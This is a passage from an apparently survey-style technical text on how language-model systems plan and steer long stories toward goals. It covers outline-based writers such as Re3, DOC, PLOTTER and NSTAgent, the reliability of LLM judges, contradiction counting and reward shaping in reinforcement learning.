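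Zhao and colleagues measured how far each method's output diverged from the ideal distribution, where zero is a perfect match. For one-star reviews, the best method scored 0.55 and a predictor trained in Yang and Klein's way scored 1.01. For the linking task, the scores were 13.27 and 60.93. The linking task used a different model and required ten exact tokens, a much stricter constraint than a one-star review. Still, its results show how hard it can be to steer text towards an ending only 15 tokens away.

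Another option is to give the model the ending as an input. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2020), in *Narrative Interpolation for Generating and Understanding Stories*, trained a GPT-2 model to write a missing sentence from the ones before and after it. If a story starts with Jim going hiking and ends with him needing to be rescued, the model fills in the steps between. Human evaluators judged the stories coherent and faithful to their endings, but this approach requires retraining.

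Research on robots provides better measurements of whether a model reaches an end state. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B as it wrote plans for 342 simulated household tasks. A set of rules tracks the state of the simulated world, such as whether the dishwasher is open. A simpler statistical model stands in for the language model, so the program can calculate the chance of reaching the goal by working backward from the end.

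| What the program enforced | Plans that ran to completion | Plans that achieved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Correct format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Format, preconditions and goal, by excluding dead ends | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| The same, using estimated chances of success | 97.7% | 90.4% |

When only the format was enforced, the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Estimating the chances of success worked better than only excluding dead ends. But much of the success came from the rules, since a search through them without a language model completed 83.8% of the tasks.

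Basing the estimates on the language model's ordinary output didn't help either. Treating all actions as equally likely worked just as well, at 90.7%. Some necessary actions, such as plugging in an appliance, almost never appeared in that output, so estimates that matched it closely disfavored them. The same problem would arise in stories that need an ending the model rarely writes.

Meta-Ctrl's guarantee, like IPOCL's, covers only the world that its rules describe. On a second benchmark, where the prompts gave less information about the objects, the steered model completed only 34% of the tasks. Steering a mystery this way would again require someone to define things such as coats, ferries and alibis.

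### Steering and the four tests

These studies best support the claim that steered text reaches the goal more often, since most compare it with unsteered text from the same model. Steered text also changes with the goal, but in topic control much of that change is in vocabulary, which is not enough to show that the text is goal-directed.

In principle, steering can also handle obstacles, because the program makes a new estimate after every token. If a co-writer adds that the caretaker lent Mrs Vane a dry coat, a program with a good estimate would switch from favouring sentences about the coat to favouring ones about the ferry. None of these experiments included such an obstacle.

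Making early events in a story prepare for its ending is harder. "Pretty" prepares for a rhyme only one word later, and none of these studies measured whether early clues supported an ending. Even with perfect estimates, steering would only select from stories the model might have written anyway. If most of the model's stories in which the widow confesses contain no evidence against her, most of the steered stories won't either. A user who wants a fair clue has to include it in the property a, and the program then has to recognise fair clues and estimate, from half a story, the chance that the finished story will contain one.

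In all these methods, the goal comes from outside the model, as a code, a list of words, a given ending or a scoring program. Success therefore shows what the model and the steering program can do together, not that the model has a goal of its own. Most published measurements concern style, topic or form over a few sentences. Some dialogue systems apply a similar search to whole conversational moves. For long stories, an outline can set a nearer target for each scene, so the method doesn't have to steer each word towards a goal for the whole book.

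## Writing from an outline

An outline is an explicit plan that divides a distant goal into nearer ones. The language model first writes an outline o with k points, and then a passage y for each point:

p(outline, story | premise) = p(o | premise) × ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵏ p(yᵢ | premise, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This extends the factorisation for a mystery with notes in section one. Researchers call this approach plan-then-write, or plan-and-write.

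### From premise to finished draft

Suppose the premise is that a widow hires a detective to find her husband's killer, although she killed him herself. Asked for an outline, a model might write three points:

1. Mrs Vane comes to the detective's office in the rain and tells him that her husband is dead upstairs.
2. The detective suspects the husband's business partner.
3. The detective realises that Mrs Vane was upstairs all afternoon, and accuses her.

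So far the detective has no way of realising this. In the expansion stage, the program prompts the model for smaller events under each point. Under point 1, the model might add that Mrs Vane claims to have walked from the ferry, and that she hangs a dry coat over the detective's chair. It can plant the coat because point 3 is already in the prompt, which makes this backward planning with events instead of words.

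For each small event, the program then builds a prompt from the premise, the event, a summary of the story so far and the last paragraph, and the model writes a passage. The program may have the model write several versions. Mrs Vane might shake the rain from her coat in the first, keep it on in the second, and hang it over the chair in the third, where it leaves no mark. A scoring program then compares each version with the planned event, and here it should choose the third.

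The last stage is revision. If a later passage mentions the taxi that brought Mrs Vane from home, the program should detect the conflict with her story about the ferry. It then has to determine whether the conflict is a mistake to correct or a lie for the detective to discover.

### Early neural systems

Early neural systems used much less detailed plans. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used a one-sentence premise as the plan for each story. They collected about 303,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people post premises, such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", and others write stories in response. They trained one network to write premises and another to write a story from a premise. Judges preferred these stories to ones generated without a premise 67% of the time.

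But networks given standard training tended to make little use of the premise. The next word of a story depends heavily on the words just before it and only loosely on a premise hundreds of words back, so a network can reduce its training penalty faster by learning the local patterns. Fan and colleagues froze a trained story network and trained a second one that could use the first network's activations. Because the frozen network already handled ordinary phrasing, the second could improve mainly by learning how the story related to the premise. In a story about the gates of hell, the second network contributed most to words closely related to the premise, while the frozen one contributed most to generic words.

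A premise gives a story its subject but usually not its events. *Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) planned one word for each sentence of a five-sentence story. To create the training data, an algorithm picked the most important word from each sentence of human-written stories. For example, a story about a girl who secretly rides her sister's bike and crashes became "Carrie → bike → sneak → nervous → leg".

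They compared two ways of using such plans. In the static version, the model writes all five words before the story begins, so each sentence s can depend on the whole plan l as well as the title t:

p(sᵢ | t, l₁, …, l₅, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

In the dynamic version, the model alternates between planning a word and writing its sentence:

p(sᵢ | t, lᵢ, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The dynamic plan can be adapted to what the model has just written, but it covers only the next sentence. With the static plan, the first sentence can already lead towards the injured leg. Judges preferred the static version 50% to 30%, with a similar gap for coherence. However, the two versions used different network designs, so the timing of the plan may not explain the whole difference. The stories were also only about fifty words long, which gave a static plan little time to go out of date.

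A plan for an argument needs to give each sentence a purpose as well as a subject. *Sentence-Level Content Planning and Style Specification for Neural Text Generation* (Hua and Wang, 2019) describes a program that writes replies to opinions posted on Reddit's Change My View forum. The program searches Wikipedia and news articles for passages that oppose the opinion and extracts key phrases from them. For each sentence, a planner selects some of the phrases and one of three styles: a claim, a premise that supports a claim, or a functional sentence such as "I understand what you said". The planner keeps track of the phrases it has already selected to avoid repeating itself and to keep related points together. A second component then writes the sentences.

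Hua and Wang illustrate the idea with a human reply to the view that the United States should end foreign aid. The writer claims that aid is a useful bargaining chip, supports this with a case in which the US cut aid to Uganda, and finishes by asking the reader to reconsider. Their system's output overlapped more with human-written text than the output of systems without such planning. Judges also found it more fluent and correct than output from versions that ignored style, but neither result shows whether the arguments would persuade anyone.

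### Keeping a long draft to its outline

In longer stories, the model can lose track of the plan. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. The model first produced a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline, and then wrote four passages for each point. It worked with at most 1,024 tokens at a time, about a third of the finished story. The program therefore rebuilt the prompt before every passage, in this order:

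- the parts of the premise, setting and character descriptions most relevant to the latest passage
- the outline points already covered
- a summary of the last few passages
- the current outline point
- the latest passage, word for word

The prompt includes more detail about recent text than about earlier text, on the theory that an author needs the exact wording of the previous page but only the gist of the first chapter.

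Re3 generates several candidates for each passage and scores them with two trained classifiers, one for whether the candidate follows from the story so far and one for whether it matches the outline point. Yang and colleagues found that removing this step harmed coherence nearly as much as removing the plan. Revision was less useful. The program keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and rewrites passages that seem to contradict it. Its contradiction detector scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and readers rated the stories about the same without this stage.

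Re3 includes the current outline point in every prompt, which allowed one of its stories to return to the outline after a bad start, although Re3 did not go back and fix the opening. In the outline, Shannon travels to the nineteenth century, meets Jaxon and falls in love with him. The draft instead begins with Shannon hurrying to meet her friend Hannah, and Jaxon proposes to Hannah. Later, Shannon is in love with Jaxon and tells him that she comes from the future.

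In *DOC*, the same four researchers (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) argued that no human author would write a novel from a three-sentence outline. *DOC* expands each point of its outline into smaller events, and each of those into smaller events again. The program completes one level of this tree before starting the next, so when it expands the opening, it already has the later points from the level above. It discards candidate events that repeat others, and a small model trained to detect events in the wrong order helps it choose from the rest. Each event also gets a setting and a list of the characters present.

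A prompt alone gives too little control when there are so many small events to cover. DOC therefore adds a version of Yang and Klein's predictor that estimates whether an unfinished passage matches a short description of the planned event. If the predictor were trained only on passages that matched or did not match throughout, it would rate almost any passage that began on topic as a match. Its training data therefore also includes passages that start with the right event and then switch to another part of the same story.

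DOC begins each event with this control turned off and increases it step by step until the scoring programs indicate that the event has happened. The prompt also includes the next event, so that the passage can lead up to it. In Re3, which has no such control, adding the next event to the prompt tended to make the model write that event too early.

DOC's stories averaged about 3,500 words. In direct comparisons, judges found 67.6% of its passages coherent, compared with 45.1% of Re3's. However, only 58.5% of the smallest planned events happened at or near their planned place. Increasing control further made the prose narrow and repetitive.

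### Checking the plot before writing it

Re3 and DOC write their plans in ordinary sentences, which are hard to check against one another. *STORYTELLER* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead writes the detailed plot as triplets of subject, verb and object. The model first writes a synopsis and a summary of each chapter, then chooses the events that begin and end each chapter and fills in the events between them. The program stores the events in a timeline and in a graph that links characters, places and objects.

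The aim is to catch plot points that conflict with earlier ones. Suppose the model proposes "partner – hides – gun". The program looks up the latest events that involve the partner, the gun or both, and finds "Mrs Vane – drops into harbour – gun". A review step can then change the proposal, perhaps to "partner – hides – accounts". The plan can change this way as each event is added, but the model has to follow the finished list once it starts writing prose.

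Human judges preferred STORYTELLER's stories in 84% of comparisons on average. Some rivals wrote much shorter stories (GPT-4o averaged 1,076 words to STORYTELLER's 7,594), but STORYTELLER also won 82% of comparisons with an updated version of DOC, whose stories were almost as long. The review step seems to matter more than the graph, since removing the review lowered a judge model's overall score from 89.4 to 79.1, while removing the graph lowered it only to 87.7. The triplets can also lose details that a mystery needs. "Mrs Vane – hangs – coat" omits that the coat is dry, which is the reason for including the event.

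*Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allows more thorough changes to the plan before the writing begins. The plan in its system, PLOTTER, consists of two graphs. One contains events, with links showing where one event causes, foreshadows or creates suspense about another. The other contains the characters, with their goals, secrets, inner conflicts and relationships. Three critic programs look for problems with the theme, characters and plot, and an editor adds, removes or reconnects parts of the graphs. This usually continues for up to three rounds.

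PLOTTER tries to fix missing causes and motives in a plot. In one plot, the hero, Elias, went straight from a crushing defeat to leading the climactic fightback. A critic objected that he had no reason to recover, so the editor added a scene in which guilt over missing people strengthens his resolve. His sudden leadership still seemed unearned, so the editor added scenes in which he admits his past arrogance, makes peace with his partner and finds a way to mobilise the crowd. Each addition might have required rewriting the points around it if the plot had been a text outline.

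After each edit, a conventional program checks that no event causes itself, directly or indirectly, and that every event connects to both the beginning and the end. It rejects any edit that fails. These checks guarantee much less than IPOCL's causal links did, because they cover only the shape of the graph. PLOTTER's program would accept a link from Mrs Vane's dry coat to the partner's confession if a language model had labelled it causal.

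When GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the scripts, PLOTTER's beat DOC's for narrative quality in 92% of comparisons. But when DeepSeek R1 wrote them, PLOTTER lost on narrative quality to Dramatron, another outline-based system, by 48% to 52%.

### Recording what has become true

However carefully a program checks its plan, the prose will add details that the plan does not contain. If the detective mentions in chapter two that he can't swim, he should not rescue anyone from the harbour in chapter thirty. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, target contradictions of this kind. Their system, NSTAgent, freezes a chapter outline at the start and keeps a separate record that the model updates after every chapter. The record has three parts:

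- Character states, such as each character's location, goals, knowledge and possessions. A new description replaces the old one.
- Past events that may matter later and are not already in the outline.
- Future requirements, which are promises the story has made to the reader, such as an unexplained clue or a question that nobody has answered.

After chapter t, the program updates the list of promises F as follows:

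Fₜ = (Fₜ₋₁ ∪ new promises) \ fulfilled promises

In the story of Mrs Vane, the first chapter might prompt the entry "explain why her coat left no mark on the chair", which would remain until the accusation. The program then has an explicit note of something a good ending needs, even if the outline does not mention it.

When the model writes a chapter, it receives the outline and the record but none of the earlier prose. It can search or reread earlier chapters and correct factual errors in them. Even when the text reached 100,000 words, the record typically contained only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten open promises.

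Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a system that used the same outline but rewrote a running summary after each chapter. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, a judge model found 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in NSTAgent's 100,000-word stories and 11.8 in the other system's. The judge looked for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, because judges miss many contradictions when they search a whole novel. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 7.2 and 9.4, but the two systems did about equally well at 10,000 words, which suggests that a strong model can keep a short story consistent with a summary alone.

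The record reduced both rereading and inconsistencies. In an experiment with 20,000-word stories, removing it led the model to consult earlier chapters about 53 times per story instead of 31, yet contradictions still rose from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words, and the model left more plot threads unresolved. Rereading did not make up for the missing record because the model needed some cue that a forgotten promise existed before it could search for it.

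### Stating an intention before each sentence

A plan can also be very short and come just before the text it guides. In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) tested Speaking with Intent, a method in which a model must state its intention before every sentence. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and changed only its instructions. When asked to summarise a news story about a dog that lifts a tennis ball with its paws, the model wrote that it would describe the trick, then described it. Next it wrote that it would mention the dog's other interests, and did so. After working through the article this way, it wrote a final summary.

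On six collections of articles and conversations, the method raised the average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, from 17.1 to 19.0. Yin and colleagues also broke samples of the summaries into separate facts. On average across the collections, the share of a summary's facts that appeared in the reference rose from 22% to 30%, but the share of the reference's facts that the summary included fell from 64% to 52%.

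Yin and colleagues conclude that the summaries were more accurate, with fewer invented facts. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they penalize a summary for including a true fact from the article if the reference summary omits it. The ordinary summaries tended to be longer, and so to include more of these facts. The method also gave the model a point-by-point draft to work from, which might have helped even without statements of intention. Human evaluators found that the text generally matched the statements, rating the match 2.8 and 2.7 out of 3 on the two collections they checked. The model's text therefore followed its stated intentions, at least one sentence at a time, but this leaves open whether the model had intentions of its own.

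### How outlines fail

An early mistake in an outline can spread to everything below it. Yang and colleagues found that an occasional error in DOC's detailed outline led to a series of errors in the draft. Suppose the expansion of point 2 has the caretaker see Mrs Vane leave the building at noon. Then she can't have been upstairs all afternoon, so the accusation in point 3 is false. A check that compares each passage with its planned event won't find the problem, because the passage describing the caretaker's sighting matches the plan.

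PLOTTER's critics have a better chance of catching this because they examine the whole plot, but repairs bring risks. When Gu and colleagues increased the number of rounds from three to five, the scripts became more repetitive. The editor produced an acceptable repair for 96% of problems with one round, 91% with three, and 83% with five.

An outline can also be too rigid. If a co-writer added that the caretaker had lent Mrs Vane the dry coat, Re3 and DOC would still continue towards an accusation based on the coat. NSTAgent would probably record the loan, and the model could find other evidence when it reached the accusation. But it could not replace that point of the outline, even if the caretaker would make a better murderer. Once the prose has begun, none of these systems can replace its goal with a better one, as Dehn's ideal author would.

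A flexible outline does not by itself prevent contradictions. In Wan and Chen's tests, stories by DOME, which revises its outline as it writes, had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 6.4 for NSTAgent's stories of the same length. The systems differ in many other ways, and Wan and Chen tested DOME on only 20 premises because it needed about 3,500 model calls per story. Still, any change to a plan can contradict what the reader already knows.

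Even a sound outline can produce prose that only restates its points. One of Re3's outlines begins "Sarah learns that she is a millionaire", and the story includes the sentence "Sarah learned that she was a millionaire." DOC sometimes repeated points within the outline itself. Under the point that Jenna starts to think marriage isn't so bad, the first smaller event repeated the point almost word for word. The scoring methods may encourage this repetition, since a passage that restates its planned event easily matches it.

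Such a restatement can ruin a mystery. If the planned event is "Mrs Vane's coat is dry although she says she walked through the rain", the model may write exactly that, and the reader will solve the case immediately. The sentence about the coat leaving no mark on the wood gives the same information without drawing attention to it. The outline would have to specify what the reader should notice, as well as what happens, for the model to produce that sentence reliably.

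## Whether outlines are followed and improve the text

A model can ignore its outline, or follow it and write a worse story. A planned story can also be better for reasons unrelated to its plan, such as the extra computation used to write it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a single preference score. For example, judges found DOC's passages more coherent than Re3's, even though DOC missed or misplaced many of its planned events.

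### Following a plan through a whole book

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed measurements of plan-following. It comes from Pageshift Entertainment, a company that trained a model to write books. The team started with about 6,000 public-domain books from the online library Project Gutenberg. Novels rarely come with their authors' outlines, so the team had language models write outlines from the text. The models split each chapter into scenes, then summarised each scene and scored it from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including action, dialogue and pacing. They combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and then into a plan of the book's story arcs, characters, world rules and prose style. They also wrote a request that a user might have made for that book.

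The plans in the training data are summaries written after the prose, and they account for 39% of the data's tokens. Given the request, a 14-billion-parameter model learned from this data to write the book plan first, then the plan and text of each chapter in turn. Because the trained model writes the plans before the prose, they can function as real plans.

Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on 360 requests, a third of them for fan fiction. They rated how well each chapter followed its own plan from 1 to 7, and converted the ratings to percentages:

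score = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

Chapter 1 scored 73.1% for plan-following and chapter 2 scored 65.4%. Scores then drifted downward, with some chapters as low as 37.2%, and the last chapter evaluated scored 50.8%. That last score corresponds to a rating of about 4 out of 7, not to half the planned events happening. Zierstek and colleagues consider this level of plan-following too low for reliable book-length writing. They attribute part of the early drop to the model planning chapter 1 directly from the book plan but planning the other chapters only after writing chapter 1.

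These scores would be more informative with a baseline showing how well chapters match the wrong plan, since any chapter about Mrs Vane would partly match the plan for any other chapter about her. A score of 50.8% would indicate very little plan-following if mismatched plans typically scored 45%, but a good deal if they scored 10%.

The model also lost information before it reached the prose:

| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
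|---|---|---|
| From the request to a short preview of the book | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| From the preview to the book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| From the book plan to the text of chapter 1 | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The last row is hard to interpret because one chapter cannot carry out the plan of a whole book. A low score in the middle row is more worrying. The preview and the book plan both describe the entire book, so a low score means that the plan has departed from the preview.

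Zierstek and colleagues also looked at the model's attention to earlier tokens. In 128 generated books, roughly half the attention during a chapter went to that chapter, and the rest went to earlier material, including the plans. In one book, attention to the world rules rose where the text discussed factions and their alliances. Attention to the plans remained strong in later chapters, even though the text followed them less closely.

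A model can therefore attend to a plan without carrying it out, just as the probing studies in section three showed that a model can have access to information that does not affect its text in the expected way. Zierstek and colleagues intervened on some of the model's internal features, but to test its choices between words. The strongest feature favoured words of conflict or danger over words of peace or comfort in 79% of 24 tests. A direct test of plan use would change an event in a later chapter's plan and check whether the chapter changed with it.

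The company also reports that its model writes better first chapters than leading general-purpose models. It beat GPT-5.5 on all seven automatic tests, which were based on narrative theory, and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. On one test, 32.2% of its chapters left an important mystery open, compared with less than 8% for each rival. But the company wrote the requests and designed the tests itself. Because the rivals were general-purpose models, the advantage could also come from training on human novels and have little to do with plans. The poor plan-following scores are more credible than the wins, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's failures.

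### Comparing stories with and without outlines

Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested seven writing methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three used no outline: writing directly, reasoning step by step first, and revising a draft. The same model scored the results from 0 to 10 on two scales, HANNA and WriteJudge.

| Method | Outline? | HANNA overall | WriteJudge overall |
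|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | Yes | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Writing directly | No | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter | Yes | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | Yes | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | Yes | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Revising a draft | No | 5.50 | 6.06 |

Writing directly also had the highest coherence score on WriteJudge, at 6.9. On HANNA's coherence scale, SuperWriter and StoryWriter tied for first at 6.8, only 0.1 ahead of writing directly.

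This ranking is not at all firm. Each average comes from nine outputs, three at each of three lengths. SuperWriter's HANNA scores had a standard deviation of 0.91 and those for direct writing 1.59, so the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

√((0.91² + 1.59²) / 9) ≈ 0.6

The difference itself is only 0.43. The results are compatible with outlines making no difference, and also with a moderate benefit or harm.

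The set-up also disadvantaged some of the outline systems. Song gave every method an existing text to work from instead of a premise, which left some of these systems' planning tools unused. Song also tested SuperWriter and CogWriter with important parts switched off, and StoryWriter without its writing component, and therefore treats the rankings as only suggestive. Better outlines tended to go with better writing, but the rank correlations were moderate, from 0.43 to 0.58.

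Removing the outline from an otherwise unchanged system is a more direct test. *MUSE* (2026) did this with a story-writing system on four models. On one of its two quality measures, the full system averaged 71.75, the system without its outline stages 65.33, and simple prompting 63.75, so removing the outline erased most of the system's advantage. The outline mattered less in *TaleFrame* (2025), which trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different parts of the story description missing. Leaving out the characters' relationships or the story's entities did the most damage, while leaving out the outline mainly affected readability.

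Tests that remove the plan often change other things too. When *RAPID* (2025) dropped the plan from a system that writes articles, it also switched to writing the sections in parallel, without reference to one another. The articles became repetitive and less well organised, but sections written in parallel would probably repeat each other even if they shared a plan.

A longer text can also score higher without being better. In *LongEval* (2025), a small Llama model with a plan scored 73 overall, and GPT-4o without one scored 61. GPT-4o did better on content (82 to 71) and on avoiding redundancy (82 to 72), but its overall score was lower because it scored 21 for length, against the small model's 75. Plans may be a good way to make a model write more, but writing more doesn't necessarily make a story better.

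Planning did not help in the one study that asked for stories of an exact length. Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) tested a method called Plan-and-Write, which shares only its name with Yao and colleagues' system. They asked six models for a story of a given number of words about a boy who finds a magical book, either with a plain request or with instructions to outline the story first. Five of the six came closer to the target with the plain request. On summaries, the planning prompts did better for four of the six.

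The story result is weak evidence against outlines because the test used one premise and did not measure the quality of the stories. Most of the differences were also small compared with the variation between attempts. For example, one model's average error was 8.0% of the target with the plain request and 11.3% with planning, with standard deviations of 9.3 and 8.2 percentage points.

More structure helped in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (Zhang and Davis, 2026). Its system specifies what happens at key points in a story and how each character has changed by then, much as animators draw the important frames of a movement and fill in those between. GPT-4.1 describes each event in the first person from each character's point of view, then uses details from these accounts to write the scene in the third person.

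A model trained on experts' preferences compared the system's stories with those GPT-4.1 wrote from the same outlines using an ordinary prompt. It chose the system's story in 72 of 100 pairs. Three professional writers judged 30 of the pairs, and a majority preferred the system's story in 25 of them. The writers praised physical details such as knees that itched from kneeling, though some found the stories overwritten.

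Because both versions had the same outline, this experiment doesn't test whether an outline is better than none. It shows that an outline may leave out things that good prose needs, such as how an event feels to the people in it. The system also used many more model calls than the ordinary prompt. Using the same amount of computation with the ordinary prompt, for instance to generate several drafts and choose the best, might have narrowed the gap.

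### How far to trust the judges

Many of these results depend on language models as judges. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared a language-model judge with human raters on 100 stories by people and 100 by five models. The human raters gave the two groups of stories similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every model-written story a 5. If a judge gives full marks to both the planned and the unplanned version of a story, its scores cannot show any effect of the plan.

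On the human-written stories, Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Agreement between the judge and the human raters was highest for how elaborate the stories were, with a τ of 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means that their rankings matched on about 65% of pairs. For surprise, τ was 0.01, no better than chance. This is a serious problem for evaluating mysteries, where the plan exists largely to produce a surprise.

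A model used as a judge can also be too strict to be useful. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model had to separate 150 creative pieces of writing from 150 uncreative ones. It labeled only three pieces as creative, all correctly, so its accuracy was 51%.

Judges do better with narrower questions, though the evidence is mixed. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) asked three people and Gemini 2.5 Pro how well stories reflected a given proverb. The average of all four ratings had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. That is slightly lower than the 0.88 for the three people alone, whereas adding a fourth person as consistent as the others would have raised it to about 0.91.

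Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Narrative Rendering for Enhanced Assisted Writing*, studied a task close to plan-following, in which a model adds description to a short story without adding events. Three human experts gave GPT-5-thinking 2.83 out of 5 for keeping to the events, while a Claude model gave it 4.29. Both ranked Lu and colleagues' own system higher, but the Claude model's score understated how often GPT-5-thinking strayed from the events. Pageshift's percentages could be too high in the same way.

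*RAVEL* (2026) compared a model judge with 36 people who had writing expertise, and found that a high-quality reference text improved their agreement more than scoring instructions did. A new story has no such reference. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend measuring particular features of a narrative rather than seeking a single benchmark for quality.

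### Counting contradictions and plot holes

A plan should help to prevent contradictions, which are one such feature. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models and writing systems for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. An automatic checker found 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by a reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 0.674 and 1.033 in those by two planning systems, SuperWriter and DOME. A strong model can therefore keep a story of this length consistent without an outside planner. The comparison does not show that planning causes contradictions, because the two planning systems used different underlying models.

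Most models contradicted themselves more often when given only a minimal set-up than when given a plot outline to expand. This is consistent with a plan helping, but the two kinds of prompt were based on different stories. Contradictions were most common around the middle of a story and often concerned facts from the first third.

The counts depend heavily on who or what does the counting. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. Their checker found 55% of them, while two professional web novelists found 14% on average, so human readers are a poor standard for this task. For DOME's stories, Wan and Chen's judge counted about sixteen times as many contradictions per 10,000 words as Li and colleagues' checker did. The two papers used different DOME stories, but a gap this large makes it unsafe to compare counts across papers.

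The checker also cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions. Mrs Vane's dry coat contradicts her walk through the rain, but the mystery depends on this clue, and a system that removed every contradiction would remove it.

A plot hole is any break in a story's logic. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, report that automatic detection found plot holes more than twice as often in stories by language models as in the human-written originals. Even when models only summarised existing stories, the rate rose by more than 50%. A system that summarises earlier chapters to guide later ones may therefore introduce plot holes through the summaries.

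### Isolating the plan's effect

A better experiment would use one model and about 200 premises, and write four versions of each story to the same target length:

1. With an outline.
2. Without an outline, but with the same amount of computation, spent on extra drafts and revision.
3. With the same outline, but with its points shuffled.
4. With an outline that changes the ending, for example by making the partner guilty instead of Mrs Vane.

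Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show whether planning is a better use of computation than redrafting. The shuffled outline mentions the same people and events, so if version 3 is as good as version 1, the order of events in the plan contributes little. Version 4 supplies the missing baseline for plan-following. If s is the rating of how well a story matches an outline, the useful measure is

F = s(story, its own outline) − s(story, the outline with the other ending)

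F would be near zero for a story that suits either culprit. Raters should calculate F separately for the chapters before the solution, since a model could write the right ending without setting it up.

Human readers would then choose the story they prefer from each pair, without knowing which one was planned. If they prefer planned stories 60% of the time, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers would list each story's intended lies and false clues beforehand, so that these are not counted as contradictions.

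The experiment could show that a model follows its outlines closely but that readers like the redrafted stories just as much. Outlines would then be useful when someone needs a particular ending, but not for improving stories in general.

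## Reinforcement learning for stories

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas an outline puts the goal of a story in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. Because the reward can depend on the whole story, the quality of an ending can affect how the model learns to write the first page. It is difficult to find a reward that rises only when the story gets better.

### From a goal to a score

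In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 or 0. A story has no single correct answer, because many different chapters could follow a given one and readers would disagree about which is best. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards like those used in mathematics as generally infeasible for open-ended writing. Researchers instead base rewards on something they can measure, such as a chosen event, the text of a published book or a judge's verdict.

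Most recent systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several drafts for the same request, and a program gives each draft a reward r and compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in drafts with a positive A and lowers it in drafts with a negative A. Suppose the model writes four mysteries, and only the one in which Mrs Vane is convicted gets a reward of 1. That draft has an A of 1.73, and each of the others has an A of −0.58. Training makes both the dry coat on its first page and the colour of the detective's tie more likely. Over many groups, the effect on the tie should cancel out, because the same tie also appears in failed drafts.

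If every draft in a group gets the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If only one story in a thousand convicted the widow, this would happen in more than 99% of groups of four.

### Rewarding steps towards a wedding

Reward shaping addresses this problem by rewarding progress as well as success. *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala et al., 2018) applied it to a small neural network trained on film plots resembling soap operas. The network wrote plots as events consisting only of a subject, a verb and up to two other nouns. The goal was for the last event to contain a verb from a chosen class, either "marry" or "admire" (which stood for falling in love).

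The reward for a verb v depends on how it relates to the goal verb g in the existing plots:

R(v) = α × log Σₛ [lₛ − dₛ(v, g)] × log [k(v, g) / N(v)]

The sum covers every plot s in which v comes before g, where l is the length of the plot and d is the distance between the two verbs. In a ten-event plot, "meet" would contribute 8 if it came two events before the wedding, and "leave" would contribute 3 if it came seven events before. In the last term, N is how often the verb occurs and k is how often it occurs before the goal. The constant α only rescales the result. Tambwekar and colleagues intended both terms to favour verbs that lead up to the goal. The printed formula does not quite do this, because the logarithm of a proportion is never positive, so a higher distance score would lower the product.

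A model could exploit such a reward by skipping straight to the wedding. To discourage this, the researchers sorted the verbs into clusters by reward and, during training, made the model choose each new verb from the cluster one step closer to the goal. The model trained this way reached the goal in 93.8% of plots, averaged over the two goals, compared with 37.7% before reinforcement learning and 19.9% with reinforcement learning but no clusters. Its plots were also shorter, at about five events instead of seven.

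People translated the events into plain sentences before readers judged them. Readers found the order of events more plausible in the new model's stories than in the original model's, and were more inclined to say that each story followed a single plot. They did not rate the new model's stories significantly higher for quality or enjoyment, and the test used only five stories from each model.

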